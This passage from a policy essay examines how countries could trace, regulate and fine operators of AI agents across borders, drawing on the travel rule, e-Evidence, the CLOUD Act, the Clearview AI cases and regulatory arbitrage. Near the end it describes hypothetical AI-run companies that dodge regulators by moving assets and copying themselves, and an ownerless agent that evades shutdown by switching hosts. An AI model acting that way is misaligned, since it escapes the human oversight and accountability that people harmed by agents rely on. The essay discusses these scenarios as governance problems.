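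Providers also have to choose between fast checks and up-to-date ones. A provider can verify a chain of four credentials in about a millisecond if it has stored the relevant keys and revocation records, but needs several seconds if it has to fetch them. Stored records go out of date, so a payment might go through after the finance chief has cancelled the mandate. A few seconds hardly matter for large company payments, but checking a 39-cent purchase could cost more than the purchase itself.

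The credential would not help Anna, because she is not a company. Griffin and colleagues also accept that it can prove what a person authorised in advance but does not determine how a court in a given country will treat that authorisation.

### The travel rule as a precedent

Governments' rules against money laundering already tie cross-border payments to identities. Banks must identify their customers, so Anna's bank knows who she is and the acquirer knows who runs the shop. If the shop's server log doesn't identify the buyer, Japanese investigators could still ask, through official channels, whose card paid for the camera. The payment may therefore identify Anna even if her agent carries no credential.

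The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets the international standards. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 it adopted the travel rule, which requires a bank that sends money abroad to include the sender's name, account number and a further detail such as an address, along with the recipient's name and account number. Countries may set a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000, below which banks must still send names and account numbers but need not verify them unless they suspect a crime. Card purchases are exempt as long as the card number accompanies the payment, so the Japanese shop's bank did not need Anna's name.

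FATF extended the travel rule to crypto businesses in 2019, and countries have adopted it unevenly. The EU applies it to crypto transfers of any size, while the general US threshold is $3,000. In FATF's 2025 survey, 85 of 117 jurisdictions had passed legislation applying the rule to crypto transfers, but many of those had yet to enforce it. A crypto exchange in a country with the rule may therefore have to send customer data to an exchange abroad that has no duty to receive or protect it.

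In June 2025 FATF revised its general rule for payments. For transfers above the threshold between individuals, banks will have to send the sender's name, address and date of birth in a standard form. They will also need ways to catch fraud and mistakes, such as checking that the recipient's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to make the change. The revision keeps an exemption for card purchases but requires that authorities be able to find out which banks issued the card and served the merchant.

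FATF's recommendations are not a treaty and bind nobody directly, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a public "grey list" until they fix them, and a few go on a "black list" that calls for extra checks or countermeasures. The political scientist Julia Morse argues that much of the pressure comes from banks, which treat customers in listed countries as riskier and more expensive to serve. The IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of its GDP on average. A government that ignores the standards hurts its own banks and importers, so it has a reason to comply even without a foreign court order. Because the recommendations are not a treaty, FATF could also extend them to crypto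 without a new round of ratification.

The anti-money-laundering system has harmed people who pose little risk. Many banks closed accounts for money-transfer firms, charities and smaller foreign banks because checking them cost more than the accounts earned. The number of banks providing cross-border services to other banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, though money-laundering rules were only one cause. Some governments used the standards as a pretext to restrict charities. The system's benefits are harder to measure, but the UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money passing through the financial system.

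Agents that pay by card or bank transfer already benefit from these rules, because a licensed bank has identified the account holder. The travel rule would be harder to copy for agents' other actions. It depends on companies that would lose their licence to operate if they ignored it, but an agent can read a site or send a message without going through any such company. Even in payments, the rule covers crypto businesses but not transfers between wallets that people control themselves. Griffin and colleagues conclude that for such transfers, the compliance checks must travel with the payment or run when the agent makes it.

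The travel rule also provides less information than payments by agents would need. A standard message can include a name and an account number, which a bank can compare with its records. These details identify the payer but don't show whether the payer authorized the payment.

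## What cross-border data law teaches about names, evidence and fines

When an agent makes no payment, an investigator has to get its user's name from the company that holds the account, which is often abroad. Police and regulators have spent decades trying to get names, evidence and fines from foreign internet companies, and much of the law governing those efforts will also apply to companies that run agents.

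Suppose an agent breaks into the booking system of a Munich clinic and copies patient files. Its requests lead to an account with an American company that runs agents for customers, and a German prosecutor wants to know whose account it is. The prosecutor would have nothing to investigate in Anna's case, because her agent corrupted the Japanese database by accident, and German law punishes damaging someone's data only if a person intended the damage.

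### Asking the other government

The traditional route is mutual legal assistance, in which Germany's justice authorities send the prosecutor's request to the US Justice Department under a treaty. American officials check it, get a subpoena or court order if they need one, serve it on the company and send the answer back. They can refuse if helping would harm American sovereignty, security or other essential interests. For the content of messages, an American judge must also find probable cause. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait at about ten months.

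Asking American officials to obtain the evidence is plainly lawful, since only they compel anyone in America, but it is too slow for cases involving agents. If the account belonged to a Brazilian reseller whose customer was a company in Singapore, the prosecutor would have to wait for each answer to learn whom to ask next. Four requests in a row at ten months each would take more than three years, and companies often delete logs much sooner.

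She may not need a treaty to get a name. American law generally forbids communication providers to give a foreign government the contents of messages, but it lets them hand over a customer's name and address voluntarily. But a company can refuse, as Yahoo did in 2007 when a Belgian prosecutor asked who was behind several email accounts used for fraud. Yahoo told him to use the treaty. Belgium's highest court upheld a fine against Yahoo in 2015, reasoning that the company was present in Belgium because it took part in economic life there.

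### Microsoft's server in Dublin

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails in a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States, but the emails were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft's system had stored them there based on the country the customer entered when signing up, which Microsoft did not verify.

The government argued that Microsoft could fetch the emails from its American offices, so nobody would have to do anything in Ireland. Microsoft replied that the search would take place in Ireland, where the emails were stored, and that the United States should ask Ireland for help. In 2016 an appeals court agreed with Microsoft that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 did not reach emails stored abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. Congress passed the CLOUD Act the next month,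 and the Court dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

The CLOUD Act requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. It also lets the United States make agreements under which each country's authorities send orders directly to the other's companies. Such an agreement lifts the American ban on giving message contents to that foreign government. In return, the foreign authorities may use these orders only to pursue serious crime and may not target Americans or people in the United States.

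Britain and Australia have such agreements. By October 2024, British authorities had sent American companies more than 20,000 orders under Britain's agreement, while American authorities had sent 63 to British companies, according to the US Justice Department. Germany has no agreement, so the Munich prosecutor cannot use this route. The EU and the United States began negotiating one in 2019 but do not appear to have concluded it.

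The rule that control of data matters more than its location suits agents, whose data may sit on servers that nobody deliberately chose. If the developer of the model behind Anna's agent keeps copies of the messages it processes, American investigators can demand them wherever they are stored. But the developer's customer is the Singapore company, so the account records would name the company, and Anna's name would appear only if it were in the messages.

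### Ordering the company directly

Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence rules have given the prosecutor a faster option. Judge-Raza (2026), in *EU e-Evidence*, calls the rules a major change in how authorities obtain electronic evidence across borders. Companies that offer certain online services in the EU must name an office or a legal representative there to receive orders. The Irish Times' *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre* (2026) describes Ireland as central to investigations across the EU because many American companies have their European base in Dublin.

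Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), a request for a name works like this:

1. The prosecutor issues a European Production Order. For a customer's name, address, phone number or billing data she needs no judge, and the order can concern any criminal offence. It must be necessary and proportionate, and German law must allow a similar order in a domestic case.
2. She sends a certificate of the order to the American company's representative in Dublin. She does not have to notify the Irish authorities.
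3. The company must preserve the data at once and deliver it within 10 days, or within eight hours if there is an imminent threat to life, safety or critical infrastructure.
4. If the company does not comply, she can ask the Irish authorities to enforce the order. They have five working days to decide whether to recognise it, and can fine a company that still refuses. The maximum fine must be at least 2% of worldwide annual turnover.

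Orders for activity logs or message contents must meet stricter conditions. A judge has to approve the order, and the offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or be on a list that includes attacks on computer systems. The Irish authorities normally get notice and have 10 days to object. They can object if the data is privileged or protected by press freedom, if the order would manifestly breach a fundamental right, if someone has already been tried for the same offence, or if the conduct is not a crime in Ireland. The last ground does not apply to certain listed serious offences.

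When a prosecutor orders a company to disclose a user's name, only the company can object before handing it over, and only on narrow grounds. The prosecutor must tell the user afterwards, though she may delay this to protect the investigation, and the user can challenge the order in a German court. An anonymous user in an American case like *Dendrite* has a better chance of being heard before disclosure.

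| Route | Who orders the company | Time | Open to the German prosecutor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | American authorities | About ten months on average in 2013 | Yes |
| CLOUD Act agreement | The foreign authority directly | Seven days by default for British court orders | No, Germany has no agreement |
| e-Evidence order | A German prosecutor, or a judge for logs and contents | 10 days, or eight hours in an emergency | Yes, if the company offers a covered service in the EU |

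The regulation's drafters were thinking of email and cloud storage, and agents fit the rules awkwardly. The regulation covers services through which users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a defining part of the service. An agent company that keeps its users' files and the agent's memory may qualify, but one that carries out instructions and stores little may not. The cloud provider that hosts the agent is covered, but its customer is the agent company, so the user's name is somewhere in the files on the rented servers. The prosecutor would then need a judge's order for the contents of those files, and would normally have to go to the agent company first.

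Orders also cover only data about services offered in the EU. If the person behind the attack on the clinic signed up in Brazil, the company could argue that the order does not cover the account. The prosecutor may be unable to rebut this because she does not yet know who or where the user is.

An order also cannot produce a name that the company never had. The regulation does not require companies to keep data in case someone asks for it later, or to check their customers' names. If an account was opened with a false name and a throwaway email address, the order will return those details, although the billing data may lead to a bank. China's system avoids this problem because the police ministry verifies the principal before the agent gets its credential. The speed of e-Evidence is therefore most useful when something else, such as a payment or an identity check, has already tied the account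 to a person.

The Japanese seller cannot use any of this for its €50,000 claim. The orders are for criminal cases only, and a member state may not issue one to help a country outside the EU. For private claims, an older American statute, section 1782 of the federal judicial code, lets a court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. Japanese doctors have used it to make Google identify people who left anonymous reviews of their clinics. The seller could ask for the American developer's records in the same way. The judge may refuse, and will consider whether a Japanese court would welcome the help and how burdensome the request is.

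### When another country's law forbids the answer

If the judge in Munich orders the American company to hand over the user's messages, the company may have to break American law to obey, since Germany has no CLOUD Act agreement. This would be a true conflict in the sense of *Hartford*, and the EU regulation has a procedure for it.

The company has 10 days to file an objection explaining which foreign law applies and what it forbids. It cannot object solely because the data is in another country. If the prosecutor still wants to go ahead, a German court must review the order, and the company does not have to deliver anything in the meantime. The court first asks whether the foreign law really applies and prohibits disclosure. If it does, the court weighs the interests that law protects, how closely the crime and the people involved are connected with each country, the seriousness of the offence,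 the company's links with the foreign country and the penalties it could face there. If the court upholds the order, the company has to choose which country's law to break.

American courts weigh similar factors. In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), two French aircraft makers told the Supreme Court that a French statute made it a crime to give evidence for foreign lawsuits outside treaty channels. The Court held that the statute did not prevent American judges from ordering the companies to produce the evidence. French authorities have hardly ever prosecuted anyone under that law, so American judges tend to treat the risk of prosecution as small.

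A blocking law carries more weight when a government is likely to enforce it. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. But foreign courts may still penalise companies that obey such laws. In 2019 an American appeals court upheld contempt fines of $50,000 a day against three Chinese banks that had withheld records in an investigation into North Korean sanctions, although the banks argued that Chinese law prohibited disclosure. The court had leverage because the banks needed access to the American financial system.

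The EU has its own blocking rule, Article 48 of the GDPR. It denies recognition to a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supports the demand, although a company may still find another legal ground for the transfer. An American order for Anna's data and a German order for an American's data can therefore each conflict with the other side's law.

A company that runs agents in many countries will hold records that several governments want and others want to keep from being handed over. Blocking laws do not help it much if it has staff and money in the country that demands the records. They protect records best when the company has no presence there, but then the foreign court could hardly have enforced its order anyway.

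### Approving a country or a company

Companies send most personal data across borders without being ordered to. The Singapore company passes Anna's delivery address to the Japanese shop and her messages to the American developer. The GDPR allows such transfers if the European Commission has made an adequacy decision, a finding that the destination protects personal data in a way essentially equivalent to the EU. Japan has had one since 2019. The decision for the United States covers only companies that join a special programme, and the EU's Court of Justice has struck down two earlier versions.

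Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained about Facebook to the Irish regulator in 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. In *Schrems I* (2015), the Court of Justice annulled the first programme, Safe Harbor, because American authorities could get general access to people's communications and Europeans had no legal remedy. *Schrems II* (2020) annulled its successor, Privacy Shield, because American surveillance law still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and the new ombudsperson for complaints was neither independent nor able to bind the intelligence agencies.

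The third programme, the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. It rests on an order by President Biden that limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and creates a Data Protection Review Court for complaints. Philippe Latombe, a French MP, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework and lost in September 2025. The judges accepted that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation if a court can review the collection afterwards, and found that the new court provides this review, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

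Latombe has asked the Court of Justice to overturn that judgment (Case C-703/25 P; EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and there appears to be no ruling yet. WilmerHale, in *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), expects major consequences for companies that rely on the framework. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considers the framework politically fragile and exposed to changes in Washington. A president can revoke an executive order, and in January 2025 President Trump removed three members of the board that oversees American surveillance, leaving it without a quorum. The General Court did not count the removals against the framework because it judged the Commission's decision on the facts of 2023.

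An adequacy decision saves companies in a country from each arguing their own case, but they can all lose it on the same day for reasons they do not control. Large companies fall back on standard contract clauses that the Commission has approved. Those would work between the Singapore company and its one American developer, but an agent that picks a new shop for each order cannot sign a data protection contract with every shop. The GDPR has an exception for transfers needed to carry out a contract with the customer, which should cover the delivery address for a camera Anna wants. It would be hard to apply that exception to an agent that sends her identity to every foreign site it browses.

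The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules are a system for certifying individual companies. The United States, Japan, Singapore and others set up the forum behind it in 2022, building on an older scheme of the Asia-Pacific trade group APEC. A company applies to an approved certifier, which compares its privacy practices with a common list of requirements and checks them again each year. If the company breaks its promises, its home regulator (in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission) can act. Certification does not replace national law, but Japan and Singapore accept it as a ground for sending data to a certified company abroad.

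The EU does not accept an APEC certificate as sufficient grounds for transferring personal data. When the Commission approved data transfers to Japan, it secured a rule that Japanese companies may not pass on Europeans' data based on the certificate alone, because the certificate creates no binding obligation between sender and recipient. Certification also cannot solve the problem in the *Schrems* cases, which concerned what governments do with data. A certifier can inspect a company's practices but cannot vouch for its country's intelligence agencies. A certificate for an agent company would have the same limit, so it would be most useful between countries that already trust each other's governments.

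### Fining Clearview AI

All of these devices depend on a company that responds to regulators. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, is one that does not. Its software collects pictures of faces from public websites, converts each into a set of numbers and stores it in a searchable database. A police force or security agency uploads a photograph and gets back similar faces with related information. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the company claims to have more than 60 billion images. Regulators in five European countries decided that it had broken data protection law.

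| Country | Fine | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Order to delete Italians' data |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million (2022) | Appeals still running |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Order to delete data of people in Greece |
| France | €20 million (2022) | No proof of compliance; a further €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Further penalties of up to €5.1 million if violations continue |

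The Dutch regulator also found that Clearview had no representative in the EU, although the GDPR requires one, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. The duty to appoint a representative under the e-Evidence rules likewise helps only with companies that obey it. Clearview did not object to the Dutch decision in time and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. It told Tech Monitor that the decision was "unenforceable".

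Clearview did fight in Britain, and the First-tier Tribunal ruled for it in October 2023. The judges accepted that the GDPR can reach a foreign company whose work is connected with monitoring people in Britain, but held that Clearview's work for foreign police and security agencies fell outside the law's subject matter. The Upper Tribunal reversed this two years later in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states have kept under their own control, and does not protect a private company just because its clients are states. It also read "monitoring" broadly. Using software to collect and sort personal data for possible later profiling can count as monitoring even if no person is watching, and a company is covered if its work relates to monitoring by its customers.

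That reading would cover many agents. If an American company's agents compile profiles of job applicants in Britain for an employer in Canada, the company could be subject to British law even if none of its employees ever looks at a profile.

The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have ruled yet. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists three disputed points: whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign states takes that work outside the law's scope. Clearview also argues that an order to delete British data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That argument is easier to understand if the company cannot tell from a photograph who lives in Britain.

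Even if the British regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. If the fine is upheld, the regulator still has to collect it. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce other countries' fines, and many states' laws on recognising foreign judgments expressly exclude fines. Clearview has no known assets in Europe, and most of its customers are American police forces.

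Regulators have therefore turned to people they might be able to reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that using Clearview is illegal, and began investigating whether it could fine the company's directors personally. In October 2025 the privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, filed a criminal complaint against Clearview in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. Nobody can make Clearview's executives travel to Europe, but they could face arrest if they did.

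Fines are slow to collect even from companies with substantial assets in Europe. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million, because a court has to confirm each fine and companies appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The regulator can still collect when those appeals end, and in the meantime a company with thousands of employees in Dublin has to take seriously an order to change its practices.

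American law has had more effect on Clearview's conduct. In 2022, the company settled an Illinois case by agreeing to stop selling its main database to most private businesses in the United States. Getting money from the company has been harder there too. Clearview could not afford a large payout to the people in its database, so a class-action settlement offered them a stake in the company instead. A federal appeals court threw out the deal in July 2026, finding that the lawyers had not represented everyone involved (Bilyk, 2026, *Clearview biometrics settlement tossed; Lawyers didn't represent everyone involved, judges say*).

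The Singapore company is easier to reach than Clearview because Germans pay for its agent, and a German court can seize what they owe. A prosecutor has less leverage over a company if all its customers are in its own country and only its agents' requests enter Europe. That company has no European fees to seize, and it may never pay a European fine as long as its managers stay at home.

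## How operators can choose the weakest rules, and what limits them

European regulators have struggled to collect fines from Clearview because it has no known assets in Europe. An agent company could plan from the start to keep its assets out of regulators' reach, since it needs little more than software, rented computers and a way to receive money, and it can put each in a different country. Lawyers call it regulatory arbitrage when a business chooses its locations or contracts so that a weaker rule applies.

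### Five things an operator can move

The operator of an agent, usually the deployer, can move five things separately:

| What moves | What this changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Place of incorporation | How much the owners must disclose, when they are personally liable, and which court can always hear claims against the company | Duties that depend on where the customers are |
| Servers | Which country's copyright law covers copies made there, and whose police can seize the machines | Orders to hand over data that the company controls from elsewhere |
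| Model | Whether an outside developer sets usage rules, keeps records or can cut the operator off | The operator's own liability for harm |
| Payment account | Whether customers have chargebacks, and where creditors can seize money | The debt itself |
| Terms of use | Which court and law govern disputes with users, and how much users can claim | Claims by strangers, and most consumer protection |

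If the Singapore company reincorporated in the Marshall Islands and kept selling to Germans, the GDPR would still cover what it does with Anna's data, and German law would still protect her as a consumer. But the company's owners might become harder to identify, and the Japanese seller could no longer sue in Singapore simply because the company was incorporated there. If the company also replaced the American developer's model with one it had downloaded, nobody could suspend its access to the model, and American investigators would find no copies of its messages at the developer.

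### When moving pays

A company deciding whether to move can add up the cost of complying with the rules, the liability it expects to pay, and the profit it loses in markets it can no longer serve. The expected liability is the amount it might owe multiplied by the chance that someone makes it pay. The yearly figures below are invented to illustrate the comparison.

| Choice | Compliance | Possible liability | Chance of paying | Lost profit | Expected cost |
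|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and obey strict rules | €400,000 | €1 million | 20% | €0 | €600,000 |
| Move but keep European customers | €50,000 | €3 million | 40% | €0 | €1,250,000 |
| Move and give up European customers | €50,000 | €3 million | 2% | €2 million | €2,110,000 |

A company's possible liability rises after a move because it tests its agent less and regulators add fines. If it keeps its European customers, it also has more accidents to pay for, and courts can seize the fees those customers owe it. If it drops those customers, hardly anyone can make it pay, but it loses €2 million in profit.

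Staying is cheapest in this example, but the result depends on the numbers. Giving up Europe saves money if the company earns less than €490,000 a year there. Moving while keeping European customers saves money only if the chance of having to pay the liability falls below about 18%. Doubling the possible liability to €6 million would halve that threshold, so higher fines can partly make up for weak enforcement.

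Higher fines do not deter a company with little money. If it has only €200,000, breaking the rules costs it at most €250,000, even if it gets caught every time, while obeying them would cost €440,000. A law that requires companies to hold enough capital, or makes their owners pay the rest, would change this result. The calculation leaves out the managers' fear of prison, which can matter more than any fine.

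### Relocations so far

In 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook changed its terms of service so that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America had contracts with its American company instead of its Irish one. This took those users out of the GDPR's reach.

The best-known relocation by an agent company is Manus's. Its agent browses websites and writes reports. According to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026), the start-up behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until summer 2025, when it laid off staff in China and presented itself as a Singapore company. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion.

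China then blocked the sale on national security grounds, although the buyer was American and Manus was by then in Singapore. The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026) reports that Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems at the start of June 2026. Early investors, including China's Tencent, planned to buy the company back. Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026).

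In August Manus announced it would become independent again and told some users to save their work, because it would delete data they had created since the sale. It cited regulatory requirements in "specific parts of the world" without naming them. By September the founders were back in control, but it was still unclear who would own the company, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026), which summarises another outlet's report.

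Manus's move to Singapore suggests that a company's original country can still influence it after it relocates, at least when its founders and investors still have interests there. The move is weak evidence that agent companies relocate to escape liability, because Singapore is not known for lax regulation and Manus probably wanted foreign investors and customers.

The cryptocurrency exchange Binance is closer to the second row of the table. It left China in 2017, soon after its founding, and later claimed to have no headquarters. But it kept American customers, and in 2023 it pleaded guilty in the United States to breaking anti-money-laundering and sanctions laws, and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder served four months in prison.

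There appears to be no documented case of a company relocating to escape liability for what its agents do. It may be too early for one, since the EU's stricter product rules, for example, apply only from 9 December 2026. A start-up that chooses a lenient country from the beginning also wouldn't be counted, because it never relocates.

### How strict rules spread

A large market's rules can spread beyond its borders, an effect that the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect" in 2012. It requires a market too valuable for companies to leave, a regulator able to enforce strict rules, and rules that protect people who will not move away, such as consumers. Companies must also find it cheaper to follow the strict rule everywhere than to run two versions of a product.

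A company can extend a strict law's protections to all its users or only to those the law covers. In 2018 Microsoft extended the main GDPR rights to its consumer customers worldwide, while Facebook separated its users by country. An agent company could do either. It knows where its users live, so it could easily turn on purchase confirmations only in Germany. Safety training is harder to vary by country because the company would need a second model, so a strict rule about training is more likely to benefit people elsewhere.

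The Japanese seller would benefit from EU rules only if the company ran the same well-tested agent for everyone. A company can also stay out of the strict market. In 2024 Meta did not license the image-processing versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people and companies based in the EU. It had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision.

### Companies without human members

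The most extreme form of arbitrage, a company run by software with no human owner, is still mostly a prediction. Such a company would have nobody whom the threat of prison could deter, and it might hold only the money it needs for its next task.

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described a legal route to such a company in 2014. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, started from the fact that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank account in anyone's name. Software still cannot own property or sign contracts in law, but a limited liability company (LLC) can. The route has four steps:

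1. A person sets up an LLC as its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a certain program decides.
3. She puts money into the company.
4. She withdraws, leaving a company that has no members and that the program controls.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Under a model statute that many American states have copied, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Lawyers often reply that a court would call the result absurd, but Bayern answers on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that American company statutes are moving towards giving software more authority. In an interview with Cambridge University Press (2021), Bayern added that regulators would struggle to prevent such companies because there are so many jurisdictions and so many ways to set one up.

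The law professor Lynn LoPucki agrees that they would be hard to stop, and regards them as a threat to humanity. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, bases the argument on four features of company law:

1. Most countries' laws allow an algorithm to have exclusive control of most kinds of company.
2. Companies can quickly move their registration to another jurisdiction.
3. Governments, particularly in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register, so they cannot pick out those that software controls.
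4. Jurisdictions compete to register companies, so if one bans algorithmic control, the company can move to another that allows it.

The competition works because courts generally apply the law of the place where a company is incorporated to its internal organisation, even when it does business elsewhere. In *Centros* (1999), a Danish couple had registered a company in Britain to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. The EU's Court of Justice held that Denmark could not refuse to register the company's Danish branch. In 2008, after thousands of German businesses had also registered as British companies, Germany introduced a company form that requires only €1 of capital.

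Registries are now competing for companies run by AI. Delaware, which has almost 2.3 million registered businesses (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), is considering an "Artificial Intelligence Company", or AIC, in which an agent manages daily affairs under state supervision. In a Delaware News release, Senator Stephanie Hansen welcomed the project for "putting Delaware ahead of other states". Argentina's president, Javier Milei, wants "non-human corporations" as part of a plan to attract AI companies (Jaureguy, 2026, *Milei permitirá que "corporaciones no humanas" sean dirigidas por IA*).

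Neither proposal goes as far as LoPucki predicted:

- **Delaware.** In the description that the plan's backers gave Fortune (2026), each AIC has a single member, who must keep it adequately capitalised. The member is otherwise shielded from its debts, except in cases of fraud or wilful lawbreaking, and the AIC has to log its activities.
- **Argentina.** The most autonomous form needs no shareholders, but it does need a human representative for acts that require a person's signature and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*.

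These safeguards have gaps. An AIC's member can itself be a company, so finding a human may mean tracing several layers of owners. The Delaware draft would exempt many records from public disclosure, which could make it hard for a foreign shop to check whether an AIC can pay its debts. Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the programme set out the plan with the head of Norm Ai, the company developing it.

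Argentina's earlier draft company law would ban front persons and make them liable without limit, but only after the company's assets run out (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026)). That would make renting out one's name riskier, but only if the front person has money that a court can reach.

Neither proposal is law. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that by mid-November nobody had introduced the Delaware bill in the state legislature, and that the chairman of the U.S. House Oversight Committee had demanded documents about it. Argentina's bill was back in a Senate committee in August, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Senado*, and there appears to have been no vote since.

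Supporters and critics of LoPucki could both cite these drafts. Registries compete for companies run by AI, but legislators have so far kept someone responsible for those companies' debts. Special laws may also hardly matter, because the owner of an ordinary LLC can already leave its decisions to software. Nobody seems to know how many owners do this, and a low count would be weak evidence that the practice is rare if governments cannot identify who controls a company.

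*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) objects to legal personhood for AI itself, warning that people could use it to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its maker could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which owns nothing. Commerce does not need AI to have legal personhood, because existing law on electronic transactions already lets software make contracts for people.

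Markovic (2026), in *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*, reports the researchers Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre's account of how such companies might resist regulators. In their scenario, thousands of them register in the Marshall Islands and do business in America or Europe. When a regulator pursues one, the group files court challenges, moves its assets to sister companies and creates new ones. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but those bans would not help, because each company would be an ordinary one run by software.

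Hoel and Aguirre want every company operating in a country to have an identifiable human who actually controls it. They have not worked out how far a country could impose this on companies formed abroad, or how to stop people from taking money to be named as the responsible human. They are advocates for one side, and the scenario they describe has not happened.

### Agents with money but no reachable principal

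An agent may not need a company. It could sell data to other agents for stablecoins and rent servers with the proceeds. If whoever launched it has died or cannot be found, the Japanese seller has nobody to sue.

A memberless company would be slightly better for the seller, since it can be sued and can own assets that a court can seize. An agent with only a wallet still depends on others. A hosting company can switch off the agent's server, and the issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins at a given address. The agent could copy itself to another host or switch to Bitcoin, which nobody can freeze in this way, so each measure may work only once.

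### Port inspections and lax flags

Shipping has dealt with lax registries for a century. A ship follows the safety and labour rules of the country whose flag it flies, and some countries let foreign owners register their ships there. In 1922 the owners of two American cruise ships moved them to Panama's registry so that they could serve alcohol on board during Prohibition. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now have the largest registries.

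In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker registered in Liberia, broke up off Brittany and spilled more than 200,000 tonnes of oil. European countries could not make Liberia inspect its ships better, so in 1982 fourteen of them agreed to inspect foreign ships in their own ports. Inspectors can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, and ports can refuse ships that inspectors have repeatedly detained. The countries also rank flags by their detention records and inspect ships under badly ranked flags more often.

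Ships with a lax flag therefore lose time and money, much as banks do when their country is put on a financial grey list. Liberia and the Marshall Islands remain open to foreign owners but have both made the best-ranked list, while Panama dropped off it in 2023. This is the strongest evidence that countries can limit arbitrage without closing the lenient registries.

Agents are harder to inspect than ships. A ship has to stop in port, but an agent's message reaches a shop's server in a fraction of a second. Port inspectors also apply safety treaties that nearly all shipping nations have joined, and no similar treaties cover agents. The nearest thing to a port is a company that many agents need, such as a card network or a cloud provider.

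Port inspections also miss ships that stay away. Since 2022 hundreds of old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers in Asia, some under false flags, while avoiding ports that would detain them. A company that runs AI agents but has no customers, suppliers or money in strict countries can avoid enforcement in a similar way, but its agents can still access websites there.

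## What countries would have to recognise, and whether they will

Port inspectors can work quickly because nearly all shipping nations accept the safety certificates that others issue under common treaties. They check a ship's papers first and look further only if something seems wrong. Countries have not agreed to accept any equivalent documents for foreign AI agents.

Mutual recognition, an agreement by which each country accepts the other's credentials, tests or decisions as good enough, could cover four things:

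| What a country recognises | Example in Anna's case | What the country no longer does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Agent credential | Japan accepts a Singapore-issued record that the Singapore company stands behind the agent | Check who the company is |
| Safety test or certificate | Japan accepts a Singapore laboratory's finding that the agent asks before it pays | Test the agent |
| Trace request | Singapore acts on a Japanese court's demand for the name behind an account | Review whether the demand is justified |
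| Liability decision | Singapore's courts enforce the seller's €50,000 judgment | Hear the case again |

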